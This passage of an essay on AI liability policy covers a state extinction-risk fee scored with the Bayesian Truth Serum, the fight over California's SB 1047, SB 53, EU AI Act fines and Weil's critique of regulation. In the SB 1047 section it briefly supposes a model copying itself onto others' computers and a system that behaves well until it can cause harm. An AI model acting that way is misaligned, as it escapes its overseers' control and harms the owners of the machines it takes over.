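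An inspector from such a mutual might well find a weakness that could also lead to extinction. But the mutual, like any insurer, would never have to pay claims for extinction itself. Trout doesn't say otherwise, and deals with uninsurable risks separately.

#### The state as insurer

Trout would make developers buy indemnity from the government for those risks. Anyone training a model above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would decide how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in regular surveys.

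Nobody can check these estimates against the outcome, because an extinction would leave no one alive. Trout would therefore pay experts using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and an answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group predicts that 15 per cent of the experts will put the risk above 1 in 10,000 and 30 per cent do, that answer earns more. An expert who believes that most of the others are answering honestly does best by answering honestly too.

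Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests offering much larger rewards for good answers, or excluding a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. Either might produce honest estimates, but honest experts can share the same mistake. The method rewards them for unexpected agreement with one another rather than for being right.

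Trout calls his scheme insurance, but for extinction it works as a tax, as he says himself. He accepts in a footnote that governments too are judgment-proof against existential risks. This doesn't weaken the incentive, because the developer pays the fee whether or not the government could pay a claim.

If everyone estimated the risks correctly, the company in the running example would pay the following before its release.

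| Charge | Who estimates the risk | Amount | Part due to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tax | The government | $80.09 billion | $80 billion |
| Private insurance with $1 trillion of cover | The insurer | $200 million | Nothing |
| Trout's state insurer | Surveyed experts | About $80 billion | $80 billion |

Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fee because the government based it on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to take care beyond choosing a smaller plant. He recommends basing his own fee on effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. But if two developers use the same effective compute and one has halved the risk of extinction, they should pay very different fees. They will do so only if the survey also distinguishes between developers, so its experts must know what each company does inside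 its laboratory.

The fees could also be too high for any government to tolerate. Suppose the experts agreed on a 5 per cent chance of extinction, spread over a thousand training runs. If extinction were valued at $80 quadrillion, the fee for each run would be $4 trillion. A government that wanted an AI industry would be tempted to choose a lower value for human life, and the fee would then depend more on politics than on risk.

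Trout would spend the money on safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many supporters. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If ten developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would raise the total to $100 million, while a project with a single $10 million donor would get no top-up. The matching funds would give developers a reason to contribute to research that helps their competitors just as much, which they normally hesitate to do.

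### The fight over SB 1047

California legislators considering SB 1047 had to decide whether to punish a developer that had broken safety rules without hurting anyone. Early versions of the bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and allowed the state's attorney general to seek penalties for violations even if no harm followed.

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked the legislature to narrow this power sharply, arguing that the science of AI safety was too young for a state agency to prescribe good practice. It proposed keeping penalties before harm only for failing to write, publish or carry out a safety plan, for lying about the plan, and for imminent catastrophic risks. The developer would have decided what went into the plan.

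This makes Anthropic's position a little stronger than its slogan about deterrence suggests, since a company that ignored its own plan could have faced legal action before anyone was hurt. But a developer that followed a weak plan would have faced little legal risk until a catastrophe, and none after extinction.

In August the legislature conceded much of what the company wanted. Under the final bill, the attorney general could seek the main penalties only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. He could still ask a court for an injunction. Legislators also dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care.

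The reach of that compromise depends mostly on the word "imminent". A model that is visibly copying itself onto other people's computers is an imminent threat. A release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone probably isn't, although its expected harm is $80 billion. A system that behaves well until it can succeed in causing harm would look safe until then. The amendments therefore removed the penalty from some of the cases in which damages afterwards would be least useful.

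Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. But he agreed with its author that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### Fines that need no victim

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator. It has been in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, even if nobody has been hurt.

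Its definition of catastrophic risk, as Ramakrishnan notes, covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses a similar idea.

SB 53 leaves the content of the plan largely to the developer, much as Anthropic wanted in 2024. It punishes a company for breaking its promises or hiding an incident, but doesn't forbid the company from taking a very large risk that its plan allows.

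The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of those models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to do so up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine for breaking a rule can be much smaller than the harm the rule prevents. It only has to make breaking the rule more expensive than obeying it:

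probability of being fined × fine > cost of obeying

The six-month wait for better safety tools cost the company in the running example about $500 million. Even if California's law required the wait, its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly affect the company's decision unless a court counted hundreds of violations. A company with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion could face a European fine of $1.2 billion. If the Commission ordered the wait, obeying would cost less than the expected fine if the company thought it had more than a 42 per cent chance of receiving a fine that size.

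A company can pay a fine of $1.2 billion for breaking a rule, and it would owe the money while the courts were still open. The fine can work even though it is far smaller than the $80 quadrillion that extinction would cost, provided that officials have chosen a rule worth obeying.

### What an official has to know

Weil's main reply is that officials are badly placed to choose, because they must estimate the risk earlier than a jury would and with less information. He expects even capable regulators to make some rules too strict and others too lax.

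Uncertainty about the probability of harm matters most for a risk tax, which depends on a fairly exact estimate. An official can require a precaution on a much rougher estimate, and needs to know even less to make developers run tests and publish the results. Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball have argued that reducing uncertainty about the dangers should be one of regulation's main tasks at this stage. A jury has better information than an official, but only after an accident, and the most dangerous systems may never have a small accident before a catastrophic one.

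Weil has a stronger argument about the rules themselves. He thinks the rules that clearly pass a cost-benefit test are mostly ones AI companies would follow anyway if they expected to pay for the harm they caused. Rules also give companies no reason to look for better methods once they comply. And he says no regulator could write rules that would ensure safety, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability.

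The claim that companies would follow good rules anyway is weakest for extinction. The company in the running example would never pay for a precaution that reduced only the risk of extinction unless it was required to. But Weil is right that nobody can require a precaution that hasn't been invented.

His warning about excessive caution also deserves some weight. He says that after legislators strengthened American nuclear power rules in 1974, those rules almost entirely stifled an energy source that has proved much safer than coal. An AI regulator could likewise give up large benefits to avoid a danger that does not exist.

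Weil's own proposals would also control much of what developers do in advance. He would require developers to carry insurance or persuade investors to put up enough capital, a requirement he calls "a bit of a hybrid". He accepts that governments may need to prescribe security measures against foreign hackers, and perhaps regulate open-source models directly. He and Ramakrishnan both want legal controls to apply before a dangerous system is released. They disagree mainly about whether officials or the companies' insurers and investors should decide what is safe enough. Only officials would have a reason to consider a disaster that leaves no claims to pay.
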